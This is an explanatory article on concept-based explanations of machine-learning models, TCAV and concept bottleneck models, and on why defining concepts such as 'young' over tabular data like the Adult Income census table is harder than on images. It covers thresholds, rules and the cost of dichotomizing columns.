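# Defining human-understandable concepts over tabular data for model explanation

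## What is a concept-based explanation, and how does it work on images?

A concept-based explanation describes what a machine-learning model's prediction depends on in terms of ideas people use, such as "striped" for a photograph or "young" for a person's record. Some other explanations rank the model's individual inputs by importance. Researchers worked out the main concept-based methods on images, where an analyst can define a concept by collecting pictures of it. Hospitals, banks and government offices keep much of their data in tables, with one row for each case, such as a patient or loan applicant, and a named column for each feature of the case. Tabular data has no pictures to collect, so someone has to specify which rows count as having a concept such as "young". The methods for doing this developed from the image methods.

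An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture's pixels as input and computes a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". It predicts the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations for that picture. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels on a large set of examples, but training does not require any single activation to match something a person could name.

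The older way to explain such a network gives every input a weight. For pictures, the result is a saliency map, which shades each pixel by how much the zebra score would change if that pixel changed slightly. In *Detecting Concepts*, Li points out that the importance of one pixel rarely means anything to a reader, and that the explanation can have no more terms than the model has inputs. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, attribute the problem to the level of abstraction, since pixel weights mark regions of one picture while people reason by grouping similar cases. A person who wants to know about zebras in general would have to compare many maps and guess what they have in common.

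### Testing with Concept Activation Vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which much of the later work builds on. The paper's standard example is testing whether a network's zebra score depends on stripes, even though the network was never given a "striped" label.

The analyst first collects a concept set of pictures of striped things and a control set of random pictures. The striped things need not be zebras, and their pictures need not come from the network's training data. The sets can be small. For one class, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.

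Next the analyst chooses a layer, runs both sets through the network as far as that layer, and records the activations. If the layer has m activations, each picture x becomes a point f(x) in m-dimensional space. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV), written v, is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary that points to the striped side. Moving a point along v makes its activations more like those of striped pictures.

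If this small classifier is tested on pictures held back from the fitting and cannot separate striped ones from random ones, the layer has no straight direction for stripes and the vector is useless. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became separable only in later ones.

The rest of the network, from the chosen layer up to the zebra score, is a function h of the activations. Its gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises as each activation rises. The sensitivity of one picture x to the concept is the rate at which the zebra score changes when the activations move slightly along the CAV:

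S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. As Li points out, the sign depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV: S is positive below 90 degrees and negative above. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures with positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

A score near 1 means that moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every zebra, and a score near 0 means that this move lowers the zebra score for almost every zebra. A score of about 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025, *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*).

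### A calculation with two activations

This example uses two activations, though real layers have hundreds or thousands. Suppose two striped pictures have activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two random pictures have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The striped mean is (5, 4) and the random mean is (1, 1). One simple linear classifier draws its boundary halfway between the means, at right angles to the line that joins them. The normal vector is the difference of the means, (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the CAV, v = (0.8, 0.6).

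Let the rest of the network compute the zebra score as h(a₁, a₂) = 2a₁ − ½a₂². Its gradient is (2, −a₂), which differs from picture to picture. Four zebra pictures give these sensitivities:

| Zebra picture | Activations | Gradient | S = gradient · v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| B | (5, 1) | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
| C | (5, 2) | (2, −2) | 0.4 |
| D | (4, 4) | (2, −4) | −0.8 |

Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. We can check the result for picture B directly. The picture's zebra score is 9.5, and a step of 0.1 along v moves its activations to (5.08, 1.06), where the score is about 9.598, a rise of roughly 0.1 × 1.0.

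The TCAV score counts positive sensitivities but ignores their size. If picture D's sensitivity had been −4, the score would still be 0.75, but the average of the four sensitivities would have fallen from 0.55 to −0.25. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that includes magnitude, and some later authors do, so two published "TCAV scores" are not always the same quantity.

### Comparison with random vectors

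Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even two random sets that differ only by chance. Suppose such a pair gave (0.6, −0.8) in the example above. All four zebras would then have positive sensitivity, so the score would be 1 even though the vector represents no concept. Swapping the two sets reverses the vector and changes the score to 0. Since either order is equally likely, scores from random pairs average 0.5, but a single score can fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

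Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept set and a fresh control set each time. They keep a concept only if a two-sided t-test rejects the hypothesis that its mean score is 0.5. Li describes a variant with at least ten control sets, in which the analyst compares the concept's scores with those of vectors built from random pictures alone. Repetition also averages out the variation in scores between control sets. Passing the test shows that the effect has a consistent direction, but the effect may still be small, because over 500 runs even a mean score slightly above 0.5 can pass.

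Captum's *TCAV for image classification for googlenet model*, a tutorial for a software library, works through the zebra case with 120 striped pictures, random sets of the same size and 50 zebras. In three middle layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, the striped concept scored 0.98 or 1.00 against each of two random sets, which means every zebra or all but one. Comparisons between random sets gave no significant difference. (The tutorial replaces the plain gradient with an average of gradients along a path, a refinement that leaves the logic as it was.)

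Results are less clear for related concepts. Li shows a run on another Google network, Inception V3, with 50 pictures in each set and ten random sets. "Dotted" failed the test for zebras, but "zigzagged" passed along with "striped". Zebras don't ordinarily have zigzags, so "zigzagged" probably passed because the two textures have similar directions in the layer, as Kim and colleagues expect of related concepts. Their remedy is to replace the random pictures in the control set with dotted and meshed textures, so that the vector separates stripes from other textures rather than from pictures in general. A CAV's meaning therefore depends on the control set as much as on the concept set, including when the examples are rows of a table.

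### How well the scores match what a network does

Some of Kim and colleagues' findings are merely plausible, such as that red mattered for fire engines and the concept "female" for aprons. For a better test, they trained networks whose reliance on a concept they could check. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different proportions of wrong captions. A network could learn to classify by the object, the caption or both, so they measured how accurate each network remained when the captions were removed. The TCAV scores for the object and caption concepts closely followed this approximate ground truth. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the object. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the object when more of the captions were wrong, and the TCAV score for the object concept rose accordingly.

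They also showed saliency maps from two of these networks to 50 online workers and asked how much the object and the caption had mattered. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people given TCAV scores almost always answered correctly, but the original paper describes only ratings of saliency maps. It does show that saliency maps misled people on a question for which TCAV scores gave the correct answer.

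In a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, TCAV gave one kind of aneurysm a high score for grade 1, although doctors associate it with a worse grade. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, so the unexpected score pointed to a real fault. A doctor who reviewed the results wanted to make the model give that sign less weight, but TCAV offers no way to do this.

### Concept bottleneck models

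A second family of methods builds the concepts into the model from the start. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction between concepts that take part in the prediction and concepts that help to analyse a finished model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the built-in approach its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One part of the model, g, computes concept values from the input x, and a second part, f, computes the prediction from those values alone, so the output is f(g(x)). For knee x-rays, the model predicted the severity of arthritis from ten clinical signs, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

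A user can intervene on a concept by overwriting its value and seeing how the prediction changes. For example, a radiologist who recognises that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can set that value to zero. The new output shows how the model responds to the correction, but it doesn't predict how surgically removing a real spur would affect the knee.

On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 on the severity scale against 0.441. They were somewhat less accurate at identifying 200 bird species, where the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of pictures and the ordinary network 17.5%. The method also requires someone to choose the concepts in advance and label the training examples with them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), accuracy often suffers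 when the chosen concepts are not expressive enough. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 100 works on these models in *What's in the Bottle?*, attribute the loss to the built-in assumption that the concepts contain everything in the input that is relevant to the answer.

TCAV avoids that drawback but depends on what the network has learned. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the activations of an ordinary x-ray network, they recovered the clinical signs with an error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. A network can evidently grade knees well without representing "bone spur" in a way that a linear classifier can detect.

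### The Adult Income table

The most familiar table for trying out such methods is UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), also known as Adult Income or Census Income. It has 48,842 rows, one per person, and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Five of its 14 features are quantities: age, years of education, hours worked per week, capital gains and capital losses. Eight are categories, namely type of employer, education level, marital status, occupation, position in the household, race, sex and native country. The last is a survey weight. Three invented rows show the format, with some of the columns left out:

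| age | education | marital-status | occupation | hours-per-week | income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Some-college | Never-married | Sales | 20 | ≤50K |
| 47 | Masters | Married-civ-spouse | Exec-managerial | 50 | >50K |
| 61 | HS-grad | Widowed | Adm-clerical | 38 | ≤50K |

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the records to a 1994 US Census Bureau survey and warned against reading too much into results based on them. That year, $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of individual income, and at the 89th among women. Almost all the women in the table therefore have the lower-income label, so a model can easily reach high accuracy on them. A standard logistic regression was right for 92.7% of women and 85% of people overall. The table is old and its income threshold is unusual, but it is a convenient running example because its columns can be understood without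 specialist knowledge.

A network trained on these rows has layers, activations and gradients, so every formula above applies to it unchanged. Only the first step, collecting the examples, has no obvious counterpart. Wenkmann and Garreau took their concepts from the sex column. Pendyala and Choi (2022), in *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*, compare "stripes" in a picture to "age < 25" in this table. (Their score averages the sensitivities instead of counting the positive ones.) But stripes are a pattern across thousands of pixels, none of which is striped by itself, while age is already a named input that an ordinary feature attribution would list. A closer counterpart to stripes would be an idea that no single column states, such as "early in a career" or "financially secure". To use such a concept, we would have to decide which rows are examples of it and which rows should serve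 as the control set.

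## Why do the image methods not carry over to tables?

The difficulties with tables lie in the steps around the CAV formulas, not in the formulas themselves. These steps are collecting examples, finding and naming candidate concepts, judging which examples are alike, and having a network to analyse. On images, each step relies on something that tables have only in part or not at all.

### Recognising a concept in a row

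A person can see at a glance whether a photograph shows stripes, but to judge a table row they must read it column by column and combine the values. The manager in the Adult example is 47, has a master's degree and works 50 hours a week. Two careful readers could disagree about whether this person is "financially secure", because that also depends on savings, debts and rent, which the table doesn't include.

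In medical records, a patient's anxiety may appear as a diagnosis code in one year and a prescription in another. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, point out that reviewing a chart to label a condition takes much longer than labelling an image. With images, people can also name a learned feature by looking at how examples vary along it. Lage and Doshi-Velez consider it unclear how this would work with records that nobody can take in at a glance.

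In fraud detection, concepts are harder to record than outcomes. Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability*, had about 6 million payments marked as fraudulent or legitimate, but only about 1,300 of them had been labelled by people with concepts such as "suspicious payment". They trained networks on 842 of these to predict both the concepts and the fraud, and the best network caught about 15% of frauds at a false-alarm rate of 5%. *DiConStruct* (2024) also relied on fraud analysts, who labelled 2,643 transactions by hand.

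This shortage affects concept bottleneck models most, since a CAV can be trained on a few dozen examples, but even a few dozen are harder to find for a table. A search engine can supply striped pictures that only need resizing to fit a network, but none returns rows for "financially secure", and a row from another bank would have different columns. Making up examples by hand is also hard. Pendyala and Choi note that a person can compose a realistic striped picture but may not be able to fill in a row so that all its values fit together, so they used generated rows.

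### Cutting pictures into candidate concepts

An analyst who collects examples by hand can test only the concepts they think of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed this limit for images with Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE).

ACE starts with 50 pictures of one class, such as police vans. It cuts each picture three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that a segment can be a texture, an object part or a whole object. It resizes each of the roughly 7,000 segments to the network's usual input size, fills the empty space with grey, runs it through the network and records the activations at a late layer. ACE then clusters the segments into 25 groups with similar activations and keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each group. It drops groups whose segments come from only a few pictures and computes a TCAV score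 for each of the rest.

People could make sense of the groups. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's groups, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. When they described a group in one word, 56% on average chose the same word or a synonym. ACE also found concepts an analyst might not have thought to test. For basketball pictures, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, probably because 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers inspected showed a jersey.

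The segmentation works because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Column order does not reliably indicate which columns belong together. If we shuffle the pixels of every photograph, a person can no longer see the zebra, but sorting the columns of Adult alphabetically leaves the table as readable as before. Adult's 14 columns form 16,383 possible groups, of which only 105 consist of adjacent columns, and with 100 columns the number of groups exceeds 10³⁰. Ghorbani and colleagues kept to images because grouping inputs into meaningful units is simple there. For tables, an algorithm has to learn the groups from something other than position.

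Part of a table row also cannot be run through the model by itself, as an image segment can. A model trained on Adult cannot process "age 23, 20 hours a week" without values for the other 12 columns, and any values the analyst fills in will describe a particular kind of person. *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024) compares how explanation methods handle this problem for different kinds of data. These methods describe an input as a list of understandable pieces, each either present or absent, and then switch pieces off to see how the prediction changes. They can delete a word from a sentence or cover a segment of a picture with a colour. In a table, they usually replace the value with a random one from a different range, so the same list of present and absent pieces can correspond to many different rows.

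Even on images, covering a segment only approximates removing its information. In one of Sokol and Flach's examples, a network gave a photograph of a dog an 84% probability of being an Eskimo dog. They divided the picture into 11 segments and covered all but one. The probability fell to 15% when they used black, but only to 78% when they filled each covered segment with its own average colour. Sokol and Flach still consider tables by far the most complicated case, because the analyst must first choose the ranges and people find it hard to picture what "switching off" an age means.

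### Pretrained models that recognise named concepts

Software can now do much of the labelling for pictures. A vision-language model converts pictures and phrases into vectors, and its training on captioned pictures gives a picture and a fitting phrase similar vectors. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get concept values from these vectors. To score a picture for "striped", the program multiplies the picture's vector by the vector for "striped", subtracts the average over the training pictures and divides by the standard deviation. An analyst can therefore score every picture for a concept by typing the concept's name, without labelling any pictures.

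The scores do not guarantee that a model uses the concepts as named. In many recent bottleneck models, one matrix turns the image's features into concept values and a second matrix turns those into a prediction. The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so the model can learn the same predictions whatever the concepts are. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, such models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a set of 100 classes.

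Less of this help has been available for tables. In the catalogue of bottleneck models that Knab and colleagues compiled, more than 80% of the papers use only images. Seven use tables, and two of those use only tables. One of these is *TabCBM*, which proposed a definition of a concept for tables because earlier research had concentrated on images and graphs. However, one work in the catalogue, by Feng and colleagues in 2025, includes tables in its data and takes both the concepts and their labels from a pretrained model.

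The other tools from 2025 and 2026 mostly interpret the parts of a table, such as its headings and codes. *Columbo* (2025) uses a language model to expand abbreviated column names. Given only the heading RUSS_CD, a model may answer "Russian", but given the table's name, RUSSELL_INDEX, as well, it can work out "Russell Code". *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026) tested whether a language model could tell what coded values mean without documentation. The model decoded about 95% of 134 diagnosis codes from ICD-9, a published classification of diseases, but gave no answer for all 44 codes from the US drug register. General knowledge cannot help with a code that a company invented for its own use.

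Models that predict from tables are also starting to read text. Mindful Modeler's *Tabular ML is entering a new benchmark era* describes how TabPFN-3.0, a network pretrained for use on many different tables, was tested on data with text columns. It also describes a new benchmark of 40 datasets that combine tables with text or images. A model that can read a doctor's note alongside the lab values has more information, but this is still some way from letting a user type "financially secure" and get a trustworthy score for each row. A language model could produce such a score from a row written out as text, but it would lack the same columns that a human reader lacks.

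### Measuring which rows are alike

To group similar examples, a program needs a measure of distance. All the pixels in a picture use the same colour scale, whereas a table may have years in one column, dollars in the next and job titles in a third. Consider three invented people:

| Person | Age | Hours per week | Capital gain ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 22 | 3,000 |
| C | 61 | 60 | 0 |

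Most people would say that A resembles B. The straight-line distance computed from the raw numbers is about 3,000 between A and B but only 55 between A and C, because a dollar counts as much as a year. If we divide each column by a typical spread, say 14 years, 12 hours and $7,500, the distance from A to B is about 0.46 and the distance from A to C is about 4.3, so changing only the units makes B the closer match.

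Categories require a further choice about how much a difference between them should count. A common approach gives each marital status its own column of zeros and ones. Two people with different statuses then differ by 1 in two of these columns, which adds 2 to the squared distance. On the scale above, this equals an age gap of about 20 years. The data give no basis for deciding whether being widowed instead of married should count for 20 years, five or none.

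Missing values are just as awkward, because a blank occupation might mean that someone has no job or that nobody wrote it down. Filling the gap with the most common occupation makes the person similar to everyone in that job, while treating "missing" as its own category makes all the people with blanks similar to one another. In hospital data, a missing test result often means that the doctor saw no reason to order the test, so the blank itself carries information about the patient.

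ACE compares activations instead of raw pixels because earlier research found that distances in the late layers of large image networks match human judgements of similarity fairly well. We could do the same with a network trained on Adult, but it would have learned from only one table and one outcome, so it may place two rows close together because it predicts similar incomes for them, even if a person would not call them alike. The match is imperfect on images too. For example, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts.

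These problems affect methods that search for concepts by grouping rows. An analyst who already has a rule or a set of labels can build a CAV without measuring any distance between rows.

### Models without activations or gradients

Many models for tables are built from decision trees rather than neural networks. A decision tree sorts a row through a series of tests, such as whether age is at least 30 and whether weekly hours exceed 40, until the row reaches a leaf, an end point with a fixed number. Gradient-boosted trees, the most popular kind of ensemble, add up the numbers from many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

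Such a model has no layers, and its output changes in steps. Raising a person's age from 42 to 42.1 does not change the output unless some tree has a threshold in between. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds, so a sensitivity computed from it would be zero for practically every row. An analyst could treat the leaves as a layer, with a 1 for each leaf the row reaches and a 0 for every other leaf. The model's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so its gradient with respect to them is the same for every row. Every row would then have the same sensitivity to a concept, and the concept's TCAV score could only be 0 or 1.

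How much this matters depends on how often trees are the best choice, which has been changing. *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark, found that gradient-boosted trees were still strong on practical tables, but that deep networks matched them when researchers allowed more computing time and combined several versions of each network. Tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and then applied to new ones, did especially well on smaller datasets. In June 2026, Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* showed foundation models ahead of the trees on TabArena's 36 small datasets, with the tree ensembles CatBoost and XGBoost in eighth and ninth place even after tuning.

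The leading models for small tables do have activations and gradients. However, a model such as TabPFN reads the labelled training rows together with the new row, so the new row's activations depend on which training rows the model receives. A CAV from such a model may not hold if those training rows change. Some fraud systems also use networks, and Sutton, Anderson and colleagues, in *System and Method for Explainable Deep Learning Fraud Detection Scores*, build CAVs from past transactions to explain one such network.

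The usual workaround for trees is to train a second model to imitate them and explain that model instead. In *ConceptDistil*, Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to copy the scores of an already trained fraud model. One part of the network predicts which concepts a transaction has, and another weights those predictions so that their sum approximates the original score. The paper defines fidelity as one minus the average difference between the two scores, which run from 0 to 1. Fidelity was 97.10% when the original was a neural network and 91.43% when it was LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree ensemble. The copy missed the tree model's score by about 0.086 on average, about three times its error when the original was a neural network. A copy that did not use concepts still missed the tree model's score by 0.067, so most of the error comes from imitating trees with a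 network, and the rest from the concepts.

Bento and colleagues can thus offer concepts for any model without making it less accurate. But only the copy computes concepts such as "suspicious payment"; LightGBM never does. When the two models score a transaction differently, the analyst reads an explanation of the copy's score instead of the one LightGBM gave.

### The objection that columns are already concepts

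Unlike pixels, "age" and "hours-per-week" are already ideas that people use, so one may object that a table doesn't need concepts. Sokol and Flach accept part of this objection, saying that a table may need no translation if people already understand its columns. The Adult dataset is close to that case. Someone who learns that a prediction depended on age and weekly hours has understood it, and "young" would only replace an exact number with a vaguer word.

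They add that a translation can still help when the explanation has to answer a particular question, such as whether some characteristic made a difference. A shopper thinks of "high sugar content" rather than "70 g of sugar per 100 g". If the concept is the exact value of 70 g, then a food with no sugar and a food that is pure sugar both lack it. Ranges such as "40 to 80 g" fix this, but the explanation then depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries.

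The objection is much weaker for wide tables. The current US classification of diagnoses has more than 70,000 codes, and a hospital table may have a column counting each one that occurs, plus columns for drugs and procedures. Lage and Doshi-Velez give the example of a record with codes for generalised anxiety and for lorazepam, a sedative, which a clinician thinks of together as anxiety. A ranking of single columns can hide such a condition. Suppose anxiety contributes 0.6 to a patient's risk score, spread evenly over 20 codes. Each code then contributes 0.03 and ranks below an unrelated code that contributes 0.05, even though anxiety as a whole contributes 12 times as much as that code.

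It also fails for columns whose values people cannot read. Belém and colleagues contrast the explanation "MCC=7801" with "Suspicious payment". MCC stands for merchant category code, a number for the seller's type of business, and 7801 means online gambling. Looking up the code makes it readable but does not explain why the payment deserves attention. "Suspicious payment" is an analyst's judgement, which may also take into account that the customer tried several cards in the past week.

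Readable names can mislead as well. *Behavior-Grounded Semantic Enrichment for Financial Fraud Modeling and Reasoning* (2026) sorts merchant codes into broad categories with narrower ones inside them. "Food and Beverage Services" covers what one would expect, but "High-Value Goods and Professional Services" includes jewellery, wedding photography, legal services, recruitment and online tools. A fraud analyst would probably learn little from being told that a score depended on that category.

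### Concepts computed from one column

Even a concept that seems useful may add nothing to an explanation if it is defined from a single column. "Under 25" is computed from the age column alone, so a method that reports that a prediction depends on "under 25" may be repeating what the importance score for age already showed.

In the simplest case it repeats it exactly. Suppose we use the input columns themselves as the layer for the CAV, and people under 25 differ from everyone else only in age. The CAV then points straight down the age axis, and the sensitivity of a row x is

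S(x) = −∂h/∂age

This is the gradient for the age column with its sign reversed. In real data, young people also tend to work fewer hours and are less often married, so the CAV points partly along those columns and the sensitivity includes their gradients. The result therefore differs from the importance of age, partly for reasons unrelated to age.

A bottleneck model gains even less from such a concept. If it receives only whether a person is under 25, it loses the column's distinction between an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old.

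A threshold gives more detail than a single importance score because it names a range and the sensitivity has a direction, but a plot of the model's predictions against age would show this for every age at once. Unlike the plot, TCAV gives a view inside the network. Pendyala and Choi argue that computing scores layer by layer lets an analyst see which layers have learned representations that contribute to biased predictions. That may help a developer repair the network, but it is of little use to someone whose loan application the bank has refused.

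Concept explanations have a clearer advantage when the column is not among the model's inputs. Suppose a lender removes age before training, so age has no importance score. If the lender still knows the applicants' ages, an analyst can use them to choose a concept set and a control set, run both through the network and check whether the activations separate the two sets. If they do, and the loan score consistently changes along the CAV, the network responds to some combination of other columns that goes with being young. An ordinary ranking of columns would list marital status and working hours separately, without revealing that together they stand in for age. Pendyala and Choi mention finding such proxies for protected features only as future work.

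## Can a concept be a threshold or rule on named columns?

The simplest way to pick out examples of a concept in a table is a predicate, a true-or-false condition on the columns. "Age < 25", which Pendyala and Choi compared to stripes, is a predicate on one column. A range such as 25 ≤ age < 50 sets two limits on the same column. A conjunction such as "age < 25 AND education = Doctorate" is true only for rows that meet every condition in it. A computer can check all of these without any hand labelling, as six invented census rows show:

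| Person | Age | Education | Age < 25 | 25 ≤ age < 50 | Age < 25 AND Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | HS-grad | yes | no | no |
| 2 | 23 | Some-college | yes | no | no |
| 3 | 24 | Doctorate | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 29 | Doctorate | no | yes | no |
| 5 | 47 | Masters | no | yes | no |
| 6 | 61 | HS-grad | no | no | no |

For "age < 25", persons 1, 2 and 3 form the concept set and the other three form the control set. The analyst runs both sets through the network and computes a CAV as with pictures. Anyone who applies the same rule to the same table gets the same two sets, whereas people judging who is "financially secure" may get different ones. The same approach works for other data that people have already coded. *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats every coded feature of a teaching video as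 a concept and uses the codes to choose the examples.

A conjunction needs a second rule to choose the control set, because the rows that fail the conjunction are a mixed group. Only person 3 is under 25 with a doctorate. If everyone else serves as the control set, the CAV mixes youth with education. Comparing person 3 with persons 1 and 2 would isolate the doctorate among young people, while comparing them with person 4 would isolate youth among people with doctorates.

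Ranges raise a different problem. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) points out that TCAV assumes a flat boundary can separate the concept in the layer's activations. Persons 4 and 5 lie between the others in age, so no single limit on the age column separates them. A hidden layer can make them separable. Suppose one activation is the number of years above 25 and another is the number above 50, each zero below its limit. The first minus four times the second gives 4 and 22 for persons 4 and 5, −8 for person 6 and 0 for the rest, so a boundary at 2 separates the range. If the network's task didn't require this distinction, the layer may have no such activations, and then the range has no usable CAV.

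### Where the cut point comes from

Anyone who defines "young" as under 25 has to justify choosing 25 rather than 30. One way is to use a limit set outside the data, such as a legal age or a clinical norm. For example, *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* (Morera, Dane'el and colleagues, 2023) quotes the US classification of body mass index, in which obesity starts at 30. Such a limit means the same thing in every table, and many readers already know it.

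Norms can change, however. The American Heart Association defines hypertension as a blood pressure of 130/80 mmHg or higher, where the first number is the pressure during a heartbeat and the second the pressure between beats. Until 2017 the limit was 140/90, according to NEJM Clinician. A patient with 135/75 would have moved from the control set to the concept set when the limit changed. NephJC's *PREVENT, Detect, Treat* describes evidence that the risk of heart disease rises continuously from about 115/75, so neither limit marks a jump in risk.

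An analyst can also cut at a quantile, which puts a chosen share of the rows on each side. The median gives two groups of equal size, so neither is too small, but the concept's meaning depends on who is in the table. In a table of pensioners, the "young" half could include people of 70. A score with few distinct values may not allow equal halves. When Morera and colleagues divided participants by their scores on a health-literacy test marked from 0 to 9, the group they called "low" contained 68.8% of the participants.

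Quantile cuts don't take the model's predictions into account. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, recommend choosing cuts that make the predictions as uniform as possible within each interval, for example with a decision tree. This describes the model's behaviour near a given row more accurately. But a concept defined this way will look important partly because the analyst put the cut where the predictions change. To find out whether a model relies on "young" in the ordinary sense, the analyst needs an age cutoff that does not come from the model.

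### Cuts learned for prediction

A program can also search for the cut that best predicts the outcome. *Machine-Learning Assessment of the Predictive Value of Inflammatory Biomarkers for Cognitive Impairment* (2026) tries candidate limits for each continuous measurement and keeps the one where being above it has the strongest statistical association with the diagnosis, as long as each side has at least three patients. It then applies the limit to patients whose data were not used in the search. Using separate patients matters because the best of many candidates will look good partly by luck. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer researchers, says that splitting at a percentile chosen in advance introduces no bias, and contrasts this with picking the cut that gives the smallest P value.

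Some methods learn several cuts at once. *biniLasso* (2025) replaces a column with many yes-or-no columns, one for each candidate cut, and fits a regression with a penalty that sets most of their weights to zero. It keeps the cuts whose weights are not zero. The analyst can cap the number of cuts per column to keep the result readable.

In *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data*, Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) used the first 24 hours of intensive care data on 11,035 patients to predict who would die later in the hospital stay (about 15% did). They turned each patient's measurements, up to 28 an hour, into summaries such as the share of time that blood oxygen was below a learned limit.

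A strict limit is hard to learn by gradients. Each hour counts as 1 below the limit and 0 above it, so moving the limit slightly usually changes nothing. Johnson and colleagues replaced this step with a smooth curve:

σ((φ − x)/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here φ is the limit, x is the measurement in standard deviations, and τ, set to 0.1, controls the steepness. A measurement at the limit counts as 0.5, one 0.3 standard deviations below it as about 0.95, and one 0.3 above it as about 0.05. Training can now shift the limit gradually, together with the weights of the logistic regression that uses the summaries.

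AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The model using the summaries reached an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.867 for a logistic regression on all the hourly values and 0.900 for a neural network designed for sequences.

Some of the learned limits look medically sensible. One was 92.36% for blood oxygen, where 95% to 100% is normal and values below 90% indicate a dangerous shortage. Another was 6.08 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness in whole points, so "below 6.08" means 6 or less. But the model also raised a patient's predicted risk for time spent with creatinine below 0.35 mg/dL. Doctors usually watch creatinine for high values, which suggest failing kidneys. A very low value might reflect lost muscle, but few doctors would have a name for "creatinine below 0.35". Johnson and colleagues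 left user testing of the summaries to future work, so the evidence that people understand these concepts is weaker than the evidence that the concepts predict well.

### What a cut discards

The American Heart Association's stage 2 hypertension begins at a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg. A cut there separates a patient at 139 mmHg from one at 141, although one person's pressure can vary by more than 2 mmHg between readings. It also puts the patient at 141 in the same group as one at 190, despite a difference of 49 mmHg. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, by MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, describes the same pattern for psychological test scores split at the median.

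Several intervals keep more information, as long as the method doesn't merge them again. The present-or-absent explanations that Sokol and Flach describe would merge them. If age is split into under 25, 25 to 49, and 50 or over, an explanation of a prediction for a 40-year-old would treat people aged 20 and 80 alike because both fall outside 25 to 49.

The loss has an exact size when a column X and an outcome Y are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and they are related by a straight line plus random noise. Give X a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call its correlation with Y r. Let B be 1 for rows above the cut and 0 for the others, let p be the share of rows above the cut, and let h be the height of the bell curve there. The standard deviation of B is √(p(1 − p)), and the covariance of B and X works out to h. Dividing one by the other gives the correlation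 of B with X. Since B is related to Y only through X, this correlation multiplies r:

corr(B, Y) = r × h / √(p(1 − p))

At the median, h is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and the square root is 0.5, so the multiplier is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. If the cut separates the top tenth, h is about 0.1755 and the square root is 0.3, which gives about 0.58. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, worked out several other cases. The last column squares the multiplier, because the share of the outcome's variance that a column explains is the square of the correlation:

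| Position of the cut | Share of rows above | Correlation multiplied by | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.5 standard deviations above the mean | 31% | 0.76 | 58% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 0.66 | 44% |
| Top tenth | 10% | 0.58 | 34% |
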